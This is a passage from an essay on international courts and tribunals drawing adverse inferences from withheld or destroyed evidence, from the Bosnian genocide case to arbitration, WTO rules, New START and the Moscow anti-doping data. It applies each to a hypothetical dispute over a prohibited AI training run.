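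Whether the cloud company knew would depend on what it could observe. Inspectors could adapt the experts' night test by starting a large training job on the same cluster, disguised the way a secretive customer might disguise it, and checking whether the company's usual monitoring revealed it. If it did, that would be evidence that the company had noticed the real run. If the company could see only that the chips were busy, it would be like Zoričić's lookouts, who could watch the ships pass without realising they were laying mines. The same applies to Ruritania's government if it had only Zenda's electricity data.

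The analogy is weakest on whether a breach occurred. Britain had two damaged ships and 22 mines to show that someone had broken the law, so the Court had to infer only that Albania knew. Ruritania's accusers would have to infer the prohibited training run itself. The Court did not rule out such an inference, because it spoke broadly of facts that make a state responsible. But the evidence would still have to lead to a single conclusion, and the electricity data alone cannot meet that standard.

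## Why did the Court draw no inference from Serbia's blacked-out minutes?

During the Bosnian war of 1992 to 1995, the Supreme Defence Council was a top decision-making body in Yugoslavia, which by then consisted only of Serbia and Montenegro. Slobodan Milošević, the president of Serbia, was a member of the Council. In Bosnia, the Bosnian Serbs had declared their own republic, Republika Srpska, and raised an army. In July 1995 that army murdered about 8,000 people, mostly Muslim men and boys, at Srebrenica.

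Bosnia had already sued Yugoslavia for genocide at the International Court of Justice in 1993. To win on the main charge, it had to prove that the killers intended to destroy the Bosnian Muslims, at least in part, and that Yugoslavia was legally responsible for what they did. The Council's minutes might have helped prove both. But Yugoslavia, which changed its name twice during the case and ended it as Serbia, would produce them only with passages blacked out.

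### How the minutes became secret

The minutes first went to another court in The Hague, the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, which tried individuals. Its prosecutors wanted them for their case against Milošević. According to a New York Times report excerpted in History News Network's *Court ruled for Serbia in genocide case without seeing full war archive*, hundreds of documents arrived in 2003 marked as state secrets. Serbia got the tribunal's permission to keep parts of them from the public on national security grounds. The tribunal's judges and lawyers could read the censored passages, but Bosnia's lawyers, whose case was in a different court, could not.

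Serbia told the International Court of Justice that the documents were military secrets. But a Serbian official admitted to the Institute for War & Peace Reporting, a news organisation, that a major concern was the effect the evidence might have on Bosnia's lawsuit (*Could Key Records Have Altered ICJ Ruling?*, 2007). SENSE, a news agency that covered the tribunal, later reported that Serbia had made secrecy a condition of handing over the minutes, to keep them out of that case.

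Bosnia wanted the minutes mainly to show that Belgrade controlled the Bosnian Serb army. Zoran Lilić, a former Yugoslav president, had testified at Milošević's trial that the Council decided in 1993 to set up a personnel centre within the Yugoslav army to support Bosnian Serb officers. Passages already public suggested that Belgrade was still paying these officers in 1998. According to the German advocacy group GfbV, Phon van den Biesen, one of Bosnia's lawyers, thought the full documents would have shown that the Bosnian Serb forces were Serbia's agents.

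### Bosnia's two requests

Bosnia first asked the Court to order production on 28 December 2005, two months before the hearings. According to the Court's judgment, *Application of the Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime of Genocide* (2007), the Court asked for more details, and Bosnia narrowed its request to the blacked-out sections of certain documents. On 2 February 2006 the Court declined to order their production "at this stage of the proceedings", but reserved the right to do so later on its own initiative.

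At the hearings Bosnia asked again. It argued that Serbia should not be allowed to answer quotations from the censored minutes unless it also produced the full text, and that the Court should draw its own conclusions from Serbia's failure to produce it. Bosnia also wanted the burden of proof reversed on some points, especially whether Serbia was responsible for the Bosnian Serbs' acts.

The Court responded in one paragraph. It said that Bosnia had extensive evidence available, especially from the tribunal's public records, and had made "very ample use" of it. Bosnia had also called a British general, Sir Richard Dannatt, who used some of those documents to explain the relationship between Belgrade and the Bosnian Serbs. The Court's only statement about drawing conclusions was that it had "not failed to note" Bosnia's suggestion that it might be free to do so, which doesn't explain why it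 drew none.

### How much proof the Court wanted

Bosnia argued that it only had to prove its case on the balance of probabilities, because it was alleging a breach of a treaty and not a crime. Serbia wanted proof that left no room for reasonable doubt. Citing *Corfu Channel*, the Court held that charges of exceptional gravity require "fully conclusive" evidence. It applied the same standard to whether Serbia was responsible for the killers' acts. For the claims that Serbia had failed to prevent or punish genocide, it required "a high level of certainty".

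On 26 February 2007, the Court found that genocide took place at Srebrenica, and that Serbia did not commit it but failed to prevent it. *UN World Court acquits Serbia of genocide in Bosnia* (UN News, 2007) quotes the Court's finding that Belgrade's political, military and financial links gave it influence over the Bosnian Serbs who carried out the genocide.

The Court would hold Serbia responsible for the killings themselves only if Serbia had effective control of the operations in which they took place. Evidence of influence, such as paying and supplying the army, would not be enough.

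An adverse inference alone could not have met this standard. In the invented figures for Ruritania, even a refusal that innocent states rarely make raised the probability of a breach only from 20% to 82%, which no court would call fully conclusive. But the inference could have mattered in combination with other evidence about Belgrade's role.

### Al-Khasawneh's dissent

Vice-President Awn Al-Khasawneh thought the evidence before the Court already proved Serbia's responsibility for genocide at Srebrenica. In *Dissenting Opinion of Vice-President Al-Khasawneh* (2007), he objected to how his colleagues had treated the minutes, which he thought it reasonable to expect would shed light on intent and control. Article 49 of the Court's Statute lets it call for documents and says that "formal note shall be taken of any refusal". He pointed out that the Court had noted Bosnia's suggestion instead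 of a refusal by Serbia. He would have shifted the burden of proof to Serbia or allowed inferences more freely, which the Court had said in *Corfu Channel* it could do when a victim could not obtain direct proof.

He called the Court's reason for not acting "worse than its failure to act". This criticism is persuasive because what Bosnia's evidence covered matters more than how much of it there was. The tribunal's public records could contain a great deal about the killings and still lack what the leaders in Belgrade said to one another. Bosnia's representative, Sakib Softić, told IWPR that the Court had said it already had enough evidence to decide. But a court can always decide on incomplete evidence by ruling against the side with the burden of proof, and Bosnia lost on the question of control.

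The dissent is less convincing on what the consequences should have been. The Court had never called for the unedited minutes, so Serbia had refused its opponent's request but had not disobeyed the Court. This probably does not count as a refusal under Article 49. Al-Khasawneh avoids the problem in his summary of the opinion, where he says that the Court should first have required Serbia to provide unedited copies, and allowed inferences more freely only if Serbia failed to comply. *Corfu Channel* is also an awkward precedent for him, because the Court did ask Britain for its naval orders in that case and drew no inference when Britain refused.

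### Critics and possible defences

Ahmed Mahiou, the judge Bosnia had chosen for the case, also dissented. According to GfbV, he thought his colleagues had not called for the minutes because they did not want to interfere with Serbia's sovereignty. Other observers blamed Bosnia's lawyers for not pressing the issue, which seems unfair because the lawyers had asked twice.

Critics also pointed to a ruling from Milošević's trial. In June 2004 the judges there, who had access to the uncensored minutes, found sufficient evidence that genocide had taken place in seven Bosnian municipalities. They said they could be satisfied beyond reasonable doubt that Milošević had joined a plan to destroy part of the Bosnian Muslim population. He died in March 2006, before they reached a verdict.

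The 2004 ruling came partway through the trial, when the judges had to decide only whether the prosecution's evidence, if accepted, could support a conviction. The International Court of Justice gave such rulings no weight, and cited the trial of the Bosnian Serb politician Momčilo Krajišnik to explain why. The judges in that trial refused to drop the genocide charge in August 2005, but acquitted him of it thirteen months later because the prosecution had not proved intent. The 2004 ruling is therefore good evidence that the minutes were relevant, but not that they would have won Bosnia's case. Opinio Juris' *Did the ICJ Turn a Blind Eye to Evidence of Serbia's Guilt?* (2007), a post on an international law blog that questioned the Court's fact-finding, concluded that it was "very difficult to say" whether the minutes would have made a difference.

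By the end of January, Bosnia had narrowed its request to particular passages in identified documents, and the tribunal across the city had already shown that judges could read them without making them public. The Court could have defended its decision by saying that Bosnia asked late, when the case was almost thirteen years old and the hearings were close, and that its first request covered more documents than it turned out to need. The Court could also have said that *Corfu Channel* helps victims who cannot obtain proof, whereas Bosnia had access to a huge archive. These arguments justify asking Bosnia to narrow its request, which it had done.

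### What the minutes contained

The tribunal unsealed the minutes in 2011, near the end of the trial of Momčilo Perišić, a former chief of the Yugoslav general staff. They support much of what Bosnia had said about Belgrade's help. SENSE reports that at a meeting in December 1992, Milošević told the Council "we should figure out how we can help them", meaning the Serb armies in Bosnia and Croatia. At another meeting, the Council heard that the Bosnian Serbs expected $522 million from Yugoslavia for equipment, construction and strategic reserves.

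The ICTY judges found that Perišić regularly urged the Council to continue the aid, insisting that the Serb armies could not wage war without it. They convicted him in 2011. An appeals chamber acquitted him in 2013, but the dispute was mainly over whether supplying an army made him legally responsible for its crimes, not whether Belgrade had supplied it.

The minutes also suggest that the Council knew of serious crimes. According to Detektor (2013), a Balkan news site, a participant told the Council in March 1993 that Republika Srpska's leaders were suggesting that Yugoslavia should begin ethnic cleansing too, which he said "would be a disaster". This is damaging, but it doesn't prove genocide, because the Court had distinguished between driving a group out of an area and intending to destroy it, though it accepted that the first could be evidence of the second.

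Other passages would have helped Serbia. After the Bosnian Serbs rejected an international peace plan in 1994, Milošević complained to the Council that they had never acknowledged his people's sacrifice, SENSE reports. Yugoslavia was paying for much of their war but could not get them to accept the plan. The American general Wesley Clark gave similar testimony, which Al-Khasawneh quotes. Clark asked Milošević how he could have let the Bosnian Serb commander, Ratko Mladić, kill so many people at Srebrenica. Milošević replied, "I warned him not to do this, but he didn't listen to me." If true, this suggests that Milošević knew about the planned killings but did not control Mladić.

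The Court would therefore have been right to infer that the full minutes contained evidence unfavourable to Serbia, but not that they contained an order for the Srebrenica killings, since none of these passages contains one. Under the Court's test of effective control, the minutes would probably not have changed the finding that Serbia did not commit genocide. They could have made a difference under the looser test that Al-Khasawneh preferred, which asks whether a state had overall control of an armed group and shared a common strategy with it.

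The minutes from 1995 would have mattered most, because they might have shown what Serbia's leaders knew shortly before the killings. Even the tribunal's prosecutors did not have all of them, because they received recordings of only about half of that year's Council sessions.

Later trials have not settled the question either. The final judgment against two of Milošević's security chiefs, Jovica Stanišić and Franko Simatović, placed Serbia's senior leadership in a joint criminal enterprise. Eurasia Review's *Money Trail* lists the enterprise's crimes as murder, deportation, inhumane acts and persecution, but not genocide.

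### Missing evidence in later cases

In *Diallo* (2010), the Court was more willing to hold a missing record against a state. The Democratic Republic of the Congo had detained and expelled Ahmadou Sadio Diallo, a Guinean businessman, and Guinea sued on his behalf. The Court said the usual burden of proof is not absolute, because a person can rarely prove that officials failed to follow a procedure, while officials who did follow it can usually produce the paperwork. Congo claimed its officials had told Diallo orally of his right to contact his consulate, but it offered no evidence, and the Court found a breach.

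In *Croatia v. Serbia* (2015), the Court declined to do the same for a charge of genocide. Croatia argued that Serbia was better placed to explain what had happened on territory under its control, but the Court would not reverse the burden of proof, because Serbia did not have to prove that genocide had not occurred. The two rulings are compatible. If an AI treaty required Ruritania to register every large training run, a tribunal could fairly expect it to produce the registration for Zenda's run, but not to prove that no prohibited model existed.

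The Court has since found a state responsible for committing genocide for the first time. On 19 November 2026, in a case brought by The Gambia, it ruled by nine votes to six that Myanmar had committed genocide against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, during military operations in 2017. According to the Israeli news site Davar, the Court's president said that the burden of proof remained on The Gambia and that Myanmar had obstructed later investigation by burning bodies and destroying the sites of atrocities.

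The Court does not seem to have relied on this destruction to establish intent. Human Rights Watch's *World Court Finds Myanmar Committed Rohingya Genocide* (2026) lists factors that the judges considered, including the selective targeting of the Rohingya, sexual violence, attacks on children and the systematic nature of the operations. From the evidence as a whole, the judges decided that genocidal intent was "the only reasonable inference" and rejected counterinsurgency and forced displacement as alternative explanations.

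The Court separately found that Myanmar had breached its 2020 order to preserve evidence, according to Mail & Guardian's *ICJ finds Myanmar committed genocide against Rohingya in historic ruling* (2026). The Gambia could establish that breach without showing what the lost evidence contained. But the order could apply only to evidence Myanmar still had in 2020, more than two years after the main operations.

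### A training log with blacked-out entries

Suppose Ruritania gives the treaty's inspectors Zenda's training log but blacks out every entry describing the training data for three of the eleven weeks. The accusers still have thousands of pages about chip use, software errors and running times. A tribunal that followed the 2007 judgment might tell them that they had plenty of evidence. That would repeat the Court's mistake, because none of those pages could show whether Zenda trained the model on attacks against electricity grids.

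If only the accusers have asked for the blacked-out entries, Ruritania's refusal is weak evidence, because the accusers may have demanded far more than they need. The tribunal could order Ruritania to let one independent expert read the entries and report only whether they describe grid attacks. Refusing that order would be much stronger evidence, as with managed access to the weights.

The International Court of Justice never ordered Serbia to produce the unredacted minutes, so it did not find out whether Serbia would have let the judges read them in private. Without such an order, a tribunal has little basis for an inference, because it cannot tell whether a state objects to publicity or does not want the judges to know what the documents contain.

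A redacted log is also easier to interpret than a deleted one, because the dates, headings and surrounding text can help show what the blacked-out entries recorded. If the headings show that those entries list training data, and Ruritania defies the order, the tribunal can infer that the data would have counted against Ruritania, but not that the finished model could attack a grid.

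## What conditions do other courts and tribunals set?

The International Court of Justice drew no adverse inference from the orders Britain withheld or the minutes Serbia blacked out, and it never set out what a party must show to obtain one. Arbitrators, human rights judges and trade bodies have been more specific.

### Arbitrators

Arbitrators are private judges whom the parties to a dispute choose instead of a court. They can order a party to produce a document, but they cannot search its offices or punish it for contempt. *Adverse Inferences in International Arbitral Practice* (Greenberg and Lautenschlager, 2011) describes two ways arbitrators can respond if the party disobeys. They can draw an adverse inference, or they can make the party pay more of the costs, though that does little to help an opponent who loses the case for lack of the document.

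In 2006 Jeremy Sharpe derived a test for doing so from the awards of the Iran–United States Claims Tribunal, which decides claims left over from the Iranian revolution. As Greenberg and Lautenschlager restate it, the test has five conditions:

1. The party seeking the inference must produce all the available evidence that supports it.
2. The other party must have access to the missing evidence.
3. The inference must be reasonable, fit the known facts and relate logically to what the missing evidence probably contains.
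4. The party seeking the inference must produce prima facie evidence.
5. The other party must know, or have reason to know, that it has to produce evidence in reply.

Ruritania's accusers could meet the first condition by filing their satellite images and electricity data and asking any foreign cloud company for its records. Ruritania has access to the weights, since its defence ministry uses the model. The fourth condition would be the hardest for the accusers to meet, because the electricity data fit Ruritania's explanation as well as their own.

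The International Bar Association's *IBA Rules on the Taking of Evidence in International Arbitration* (2020), which parties can adopt for their case, require a party requesting documents to describe a particular document or a narrow category, explain why it matters to the outcome, and give reasons for thinking that the other side has it. If the other side fails to produce it "without satisfactory explanation", the tribunal may infer that it would be adverse to that side. But the tribunal must first have ordered production, unless the other side didn't object in time. A parallel rule covers other kinds of evidence, and would presumably apply if a party refused to let experts test a model, since the rules also let tribunals order inspections of systems and processes.

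Ruritania could object that the weights are a trade secret or a state secret, but the tribunal would decide whether the objection was compelling. In exceptional cases it can appoint an independent expert, bound by confidentiality, to read a document and report on the objection.

The rules are less helpful on destroyed records. A party need not produce a document if it shows that the document has reasonably likely been lost or destroyed, no matter who destroyed it. If the tribunal accepted that Zenda's checkpoints were gone, it would not order Ruritania to produce them. The rule on inferences, read literally, would then not apply, and the tribunal would have to rely on its general power to weigh the evidence.

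### How often arbitrators draw the inference

Greenberg and Lautenschlager studied 33 awards from 2004 to 2010 in cases administered by the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC), in which parties had asked for adverse inferences on 36 points. The arbitrators drew an inference on 12 points, and it decided the outcome on only seven of those. On 20 points, they said they could reach a conclusion without one.

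The arbitrators drew all 12 inferences after a party failed to produce documents they had ordered, and nearly all the inferences concerned specific documents. They never found a fact established only because a witness was absent. The study covers one institution's commercial cases, and some parties may have asked for inferences with little hope of getting them, so the figures don't show how often a refusal justifies an inference.

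The study also separates "proper" inferences from "improper" ones, which are legitimate but only strengthen a case that is already complete. In one dispute, a company denied that a loan agreement bound it, despite evidence that it had made payments under the agreement. When it refused to produce its audited accounts, the arbitrators inferred that it had made the payments and had therefore accepted the loan.

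A proper adverse inference fills a gap in the evidence that would otherwise lose a party the case. In an example loosely based on a real award, a buyer received ten shipments of raw material. It mixed the first six with other materials and sold them before it began testing. The last four were far below the contractual standard, and there were signs that the seller had conspired with a laboratory to forge the quality reports. The seller refused to produce the documents behind those reports, and the arbitrators inferred that all ten shipments were substandard.

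Ruritania's accusers need a proper inference, but they have no evidence comparable to the tests on the last four shipments. If inspectors had tested four of Zenda's checkpoints and found the prohibited capability, a refusal to hand over six others would be much closer to the shipments case.

Greenberg and Lautenschlager think a proper inference can shift the burden of proof on a specific fact, whereas Sharpe thinks only the burden of producing evidence shifts. One ICC tribunal wrote that shifting the burden of proof would "rarely, if ever" be appropriate. The disagreement would matter if Ruritania produced just enough evidence to leave the tribunal undecided on that fact. Ruritania would then lose on it only if the burden of proof had shifted.

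### Lost records and secret ones

Arbitrators have treated lost records differently from case to case. One company said it had purged its e-mails when it replaced its computer hardware, and its employees offered to confirm this under oath. The tribunal still drew an adverse inference, remarking that companies do not normally dispose of files so soon. Greenberg and Lautenschlager call this rather harsh and say the tribunal should at least have considered how long a business ought to keep its documents.

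Another tribunal took more care when one side said that a ship's logbook had burned. It asked what the logbook would have recorded, how it had disappeared, and whether there was credible evidence of an innocent loss. The other side said the logbook would have shown that the ship ran aground under the first side's command. But the tribunal thought it would also have contained facts that helped the first side's defence, and drew no inference in either direction. Zenda's checkpoints might also have helped either side, depending on what the model could do.

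In one case, a party refused to let the other inspect the machines in dispute. The tribunal ordered an inspection and set rules for it, rather than drawing an adverse inference from the refusal. This is much like offering managed access.

A tribunal may also draw no inference because it finds the refusal justified (Kluwer Arbitration Blog, 2018). In *Dongwoo Mann + Hummel*, a company refused to hand over technical documents, citing a confidentiality clause in its contract with a third party. The tribunal rejected that objection and ordered production, but the company still refused. After hearing both sides on whether to draw an inference, the tribunal accepted the company's excuse. The Singapore High Court declined to overturn the award in 2008. It seems odd that the tribunal let the company disobey the order for a reason it had found too weak to prevent the order. If Ruritania's tribunal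 did the same, a state could lose its secrecy objection, ignore the production order and still avoid an adverse inference.

Greenberg and Lautenschlager advise arbitrators to warn the parties before relying on an adverse inference and to invite arguments about it, especially when the claim would fail without the inference. Courts do not always require this. Kluwer Arbitration Blog (2017) describes a case in which a party neither produced its audit reports nor objected to a clear request for them. The court held that the tribunal could draw the inference without ordering production or inviting comment, because the IBA Rules already provided for such an inference.

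### Disappearances in Honduras

On 12 September 1981, heavily armed men in civilian clothes kidnapped a student, Manfredo Velásquez, in Tegucigalpa, and nobody found him. The Inter-American Commission on Human Rights, which investigates complaints against states in the Americas, took Honduras to court.

In *Velásquez Rodríguez* (1988), the Inter-American Court of Human Rights applied the usual rule that the Inter-American Commission had to prove its accusations, but accepted that a policy of disappearances is designed to destroy the evidence. The Commission could therefore succeed by proving that officials carried out or tolerated a practice of disappearances, and by linking Velásquez's disappearance to it. It could prove both with circumstantial evidence, provided that the evidence was convincing enough for so serious a charge.

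The Court found that between 100 and 150 people had disappeared in Honduras from 1981 to 1984. Armed men typically seized them in public, using vehicles with false plates or none, and the authorities then denied holding them. The kidnapping of Velásquez fitted this pattern, and witnesses connected it to the armed forces.

Honduras had offered little evidence in its defence. The Court said that a state cannot defend itself by pointing to gaps in the complainant's evidence if only the state's cooperation could fill them. It also said that it may treat silence, or evasive and ambiguous answers, as an admission, unless the record or the law indicates otherwise. Honduras's conduct would have been enough to prove many of the allegations, but the Court also admitted late evidence, ordered more, and based its findings largely on testimony.

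The Commission's own rule was stronger. If a government did not reply to a complaint in time, the Commission presumed that the alleged facts were true unless other evidence suggested otherwise. The Court did not need this presumption because Honduras had taken part in the case.

Rule 44C of the European Court of Human Rights' Rules of Court similarly lets the Court draw whatever inferences it considers appropriate when a party fails to provide information it requested. The Court can also treat the refusal as a separate violation. *Janowiec v. Russia* (2013) concerned the Soviet killing of thousands of Polish prisoners at Katyn and elsewhere in 1940. Russia would not give the Court a classified decision that had closed the Russian investigation. The Court found that Russia had breached its duty to cooperate, although it held that it had no jurisdiction over the complaint that the investigation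 was inadequate.

### Why human rights courts infer more readily

The Inter-American Court gave two reasons for its rule that a state's silence may count as an admission. The first is that human rights cases exist to protect victims and repair the damage, not to punish the guilty, so the rule is acceptable there even though it would not be in a criminal trial. The second is that the state controls the means of checking what happened on its territory, and the Commission cannot investigate there without the state's cooperation.

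The second reason also applies to many cases between states, and the International Court of Justice said something similar in *Corfu Channel*. But the Court usually hears disputes between governments, which, unlike the family of a kidnapped student, have diplomats, intelligence services and allies to help them collect evidence. In *Diallo*, which was about how a state had treated one man, the Court also expected the state to produce the records that only it could have.

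The gravity of the charge is another difference. *Analysis of the Approach of International Courts and Tribunals*, which lawyers for the Russian businessmen Mikhail Khodorkovsky and Platon Lebedev submitted to the European Court, surveys the International Court's decisions and finds that graver charges usually require stronger proof. The lawyers were arguing for a lower standard in their clients' case, but the Bosnian genocide judgment supports this finding.

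The seriousness of the charge cannot fully explain the difference, because disappearances are also a very serious charge. What each court needed to find probably matters more. Bosnia had to connect the killings at Srebrenica to Serbia through effective control and prove genocidal intent. Honduras was responsible if its officials had merely acquiesced in the kidnapping or if it had failed to protect Velásquez's rights, so an inference had to establish much less in that case.

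An AI treaty could likewise hold Ruritania responsible for tolerating a prohibited training run, so that the accusers would not have to prove that the government ordered it. They would still have to prove that the run took place, and unlike the Commission, they would have no pattern of earlier violations to help them.

### Trade disputes

In *Canada – Aircraft*, the WTO Appellate Body let the panel's refusal to draw an adverse inference stand, but said it might well have drawn the inference itself. Canada had the loan details, they were not public, and nothing suggested that they were irrelevant. Canada had also complained that the panel's safeguards for business secrets were inadequate, although it had proposed those safeguards and asked for the same ones on appeal. However, the Appellate Body could intervene only if the panel had made a legal error or abused its discretion, and it found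 neither.

The WTO Appellate Body's test is looser than Sharpe's in one respect, because a panel may draw an inference before the complainant has established a prima facie case, as long as the facts rationally support it. The Appellate Body added that the inference is not a punishment, and that panels should be willing to warn governments that refusing information may lead to an adverse inference. WTO rules go further in some subsidy cases, where panels "should" draw adverse inferences from non-cooperation after considering advice on whether the requests were reasonable.

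National authorities that investigate dumping, which is selling exports below their normal value, often cannot compel a foreign company to answer. *Striking a Balance* (2018), a Georgetown law journal article, notes that the US Department of Commerce has no subpoena power in these investigations and uses adverse inferences to deter companies from withholding information.

The WTO's Anti-Dumping Agreement applies when a company "refuses access to, or otherwise does not provide, necessary information", in the words quoted by WITA, a Washington trade association. The authority may then decide on the "facts available", including those in the domestic industry's complaint. An annex, reproduced in the WTO's index of rulings, limits this power:

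- The authority must specify in detail what it needs and warn the company what will happen if it does not answer.
- It must take account of verifiable information that arrives on time, and cannot reject imperfect answers for that reason alone if the company did its best.
- If it rejects information, it must give reasons and let the company explain.
- It must treat information from secondary sources with "special circumspection" and, where practicable, check it against independent sources such as customs returns.

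A company that withholds information may get a worse result than if it had cooperated, but the authority cannot simply choose the most damaging figure. *Guest Post* (2015), on a trade law blog, quotes the Appellate Body's view, in a subsidy case, that the facts used must reasonably replace the missing information. The authority must also help companies respond. A WTO panel ruled against the United States because the Commerce Department had given Hyundai Steel no meaningful guidance after the company repeatedly reported difficulties in answering.

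This rule would suit a dispute about how much computing power Zenda used. If Ruritania withheld the chips' activity logs, inspectors could substitute an estimate based on electricity use. The rule would not help them decide whether the model can attack a grid, because no available figure could reasonably replace a test of the weights.

The bodies agree most on the need for some evidence besides the refusal, and least on whether a formal request must come first:

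| Condition | Arbitrators | Inter-American Court | WTO panels | Anti-dumping authorities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal request | Yes: an order, or a request that met no timely objection | No: silence or evasion in answering the case can be enough | Yes: a request from the panel | Yes: a detailed one |
| Control of the item | Yes | Yes, but control of territory is enough | Yes, but the panel may assume it if the state does not deny it | Not stated, but the authority must consider genuine difficulties |
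| Some independent evidence | Yes: prima facie evidence | Yes: in *Velásquez Rodríguez*, a practice and a link to it | Yes, but less than a prima facie case | Yes: replacement facts, checked where practicable |
| An inference that fits the item | Yes | Partly: the record must not contradict it | Yes: the facts must rationally support it | Yes: the facts must reasonably replace what is missing |
| A chance to explain | Usually, though one court did not require a separate invitation | Yes: the state can answer the allegations | Yes, and the panel should be willing to give a warning | Yes: a warning, then reasons for rejecting any information |

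## Is refusing access a breach in itself or evidence of another breach?

Most of the courts and tribunals described so far had to decide for themselves what a refusal proved. The drafters of a treaty or statute can settle the question in advance. They can make refusal a separate violation that proves nothing about what inspectors would have found, punish it as severely as the suspected offence, or tell the judge to presume from the refusal that the suspected offence occurred.

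The choice of design determines what a tribunal could find against Ruritania and what penalty it could impose. Under the first design, it could find only that Ruritania refused an inspection it had agreed to accept. Under the second, it would make the same finding but impose the penalty for training a prohibited model. Under the third, it would have to find that Zenda trained the model unless Ruritania proved otherwise.

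### Russia and the New START inspections

New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia that took effect in 2011, limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic nuclear warheads. It also allowed up to 18 on-site inspections a year, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses Russia of violating terms of nuclear arms control treaty* (2023). Both sides paused inspections in March 2020 because of the coronavirus, according to Associated Press' *U.S. accuses Russia of endangering nuclear arms treaty by denying inspections*, and Russia later refused to let them resume. Russia complained that its own inspectors did not have equal access to American sites. The State Department replied that nothing prevented Russian inspectors from travelling to the United States.

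On 31 January 2023 the State Department told Congress, in a report that the Arms Control Association quotes, that it could not certify Russia as complying with the treaty. The department accused Russia of refusing inspections and of failing to convene the treaty's consultative commission on time. It did not accuse Russia of deploying too many warheads, according to DefenceTalk's *US says Russia not complying with last remaining nuclear treaty*, but it did express concern about whether Russia was keeping to the warhead limit (The Washington Times, 2023).

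The State Department was sure that Russia had refused access but unsure how many warheads it had, and it treated the two questions separately. Newspaper readers could easily miss the distinction, because "Russia is not complying with New START" sounds like a claim about the number of weapons. A tribunal that finds a state in breach of an AI treaty should say in the same sentence which duty the state breached.

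Russia announced in February 2023 that it was suspending New START. Defence Blog's *U.S. State Dept says Russia has failed to create strategic imbalance* quotes the State Department's assessment, as of 1 July, that Russia had not engaged in "significant activity" above the treaty's central limits. The department warned that its confidence would fall if Russia kept ignoring the verification rules. In its *2024 New START Treaty Implementation Report* (2025), the department again could not certify Russia's compliance. Russia had not facilitated inspections since 2022 and had stopped sending notifications that had been a principal source of information about how it eliminated and converted its strategic arms. The treaty expired in February 2026 without a return to full inspections.

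No court was involved, and the United States, as the accuser, could have alleged whatever it liked, so its restraint about the warheads is notable. It was probably also correct. Relations had collapsed over the war in Ukraine, which gave Russia a reason to keep American inspectors out however many warheads it had. If Russia would have refused either way, the likelihood ratio is close to 1, and the refusal is almost no evidence about the warheads.

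But the refusal still did damage. The Deep Cuts Commission's *New START's Uncertain Future* predicted that without notifications and inspections, each side would become less confident that the other was keeping to the warhead limit. Satellites can count missile silos but cannot show how many warheads each missile carries. During a long refusal, the accusers can know less each year without a breach becoming any more likely.

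The State Department also told Russia that it could return to compliance by allowing inspections again and holding the overdue meeting. One advantage of treating refused access as a separate violation is that a state can correct it without confessing to anything else. But the correction is only partial, because inspectors who returned in 2025 could have counted the warheads on a missile that day, but not the warheads it had carried in 2023.

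### Athletes who refuse a test

The World Anti-Doping Code, which governs drug testing in most international sport, treats refusal as a breach in itself. An athlete who evades a tester, or who refuses to give a sample without a compelling justification, faces a standard ban of four years, the same as for intentionally taking a steroid.

An athlete who refuses a drug test can be banned without proof of doping. If refusal carried only a short ban, an athlete who expected to fail the test would do better to refuse it. Making the ban for refusal equal to the ban for failing removes most of that advantage. The finding is only that the athlete refused, so it is true even if the athlete was clean.

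The rule can still punish a clean athlete as heavily as a doped one. It is tolerable mainly because giving a urine sample burdens a clean athlete very little, so few have a good reason to refuse, and the code makes an exception for a compelling one. Ruritania might have a much better reason to refuse to hand over a full copy of the weights, because doing so could expose military secrets. Managed access would reduce that risk and leave less reason to refuse, so a treaty could fairly punish a refusal of managed access as heavily as the prohibited training run.

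### The Moscow laboratory's data

Russia's alteration of its anti-doping records is a case in which one party tampered with the evidence and another had cheated in competition. In 2016 an investigation for the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) found that Moscow's anti-doping laboratory had been hiding positive tests. When a first screening suggested doping, the deputy sports minister could order staff to "save" the athlete, and they would then report the sample as negative and falsify the result in the laboratory's database.

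WADA wanted the database and the raw data behind it so that it could prosecute individual athletes. WADA (2021) explains in a legal note that it could not get them for years because Russian investigators had sealed them as evidence in a criminal case. In October 2017 a whistleblower gave WADA a copy of part of the database, which showed suspicious results that the laboratory had never reported. A year later WADA readmitted Russia's national anti-doping agency, RUSADA, on condition that WADA received an authentic copy of the data by the end of 2018.

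The copy it received was not authentic. The Court of Arbitration for Sport's *CAS 2020/O/6689 World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) v. Russian Anti-Doping Agency (RUSADA)* (2020) lists what happened at the laboratory:

- On 17 December 2018, the day WADA's technicians travelled to Moscow, somebody set the system's clock back to 2015, deleted at least 450 backups of the database, overwrote the empty space on a disk with zeros and deleted the logs of these commands.
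- In the first nine days of January 2019, somebody deleted 19,982 files and folders.
- On 8 January, somebody replaced the database with an older version and made it look as if that version had been there since May 2015.
- On 16 January, while WADA's team was on its visit to copy the data, somebody wiped a disk on a second server.

Somebody had also altered, invented and deleted messages between laboratory staff. The changes made it look as if Grigory Rodchenkov, the former director who had exposed the scheme, had been faking positive tests to extort money from athletes.

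WADA's forensic experts recovered deleted files from the disks and compared them with the copy WADA had received. One backup showed that a track and field athlete's testosterone ratio had been suspiciously high before somebody lowered the figure. The recovered fragments also contained the original messages, which matched the whistleblower's version. In the altered database, the messages' identification numbers were out of chronological order, and one invented message was so much longer than the original that the software had to store it in two pieces. RUSADA's expert replied "I don't have any explanation" when counsel asked how the original messages could have ended up in the deleted space if they had never existed.

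RUSADA said that the laboratory's system administrator had been doing routine maintenance. The Russian experts said he had deleted the backups to free up space, but the disk was about 93% empty. WADA's experts found no similar clear-outs at the start of earlier years. The administrator did not appear for cross-examination, reportedly because he had pneumonia, and the arbitrators gave his written statement very little weight. They found the long correspondence between WADA and the Russians about preserving the data most telling. Someone who honestly needed to do major maintenance then would have recorded it and told WADA.

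The arbitrators were satisfied, even on a stricter standard than the balance of probabilities, that somebody had altered the data to avoid the consequences of the doping scheme. This finding about purpose was an ordinary inference from a large amount of evidence. It did not establish that any particular athlete had doped.

### Who paid for the deletions

Nobody alleged that RUSADA had altered the data. Russia's Investigative Committee, a police agency that answers to the president, controlled the laboratory. The arbitrators held RUSADA responsible anyway, because the rules made it strictly liable for delivering authentic data. They said the system would be "toothless" if a national agency could escape liability by blaming its government.

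The same rule would decide whether the loss of Zenda's checkpoints counts against Ruritania's government. If the treaty made Ruritania strictly liable for delivering the checkpoints of every large training run, it would be in breach as soon as it failed to deliver them, no matter who had overwritten them.

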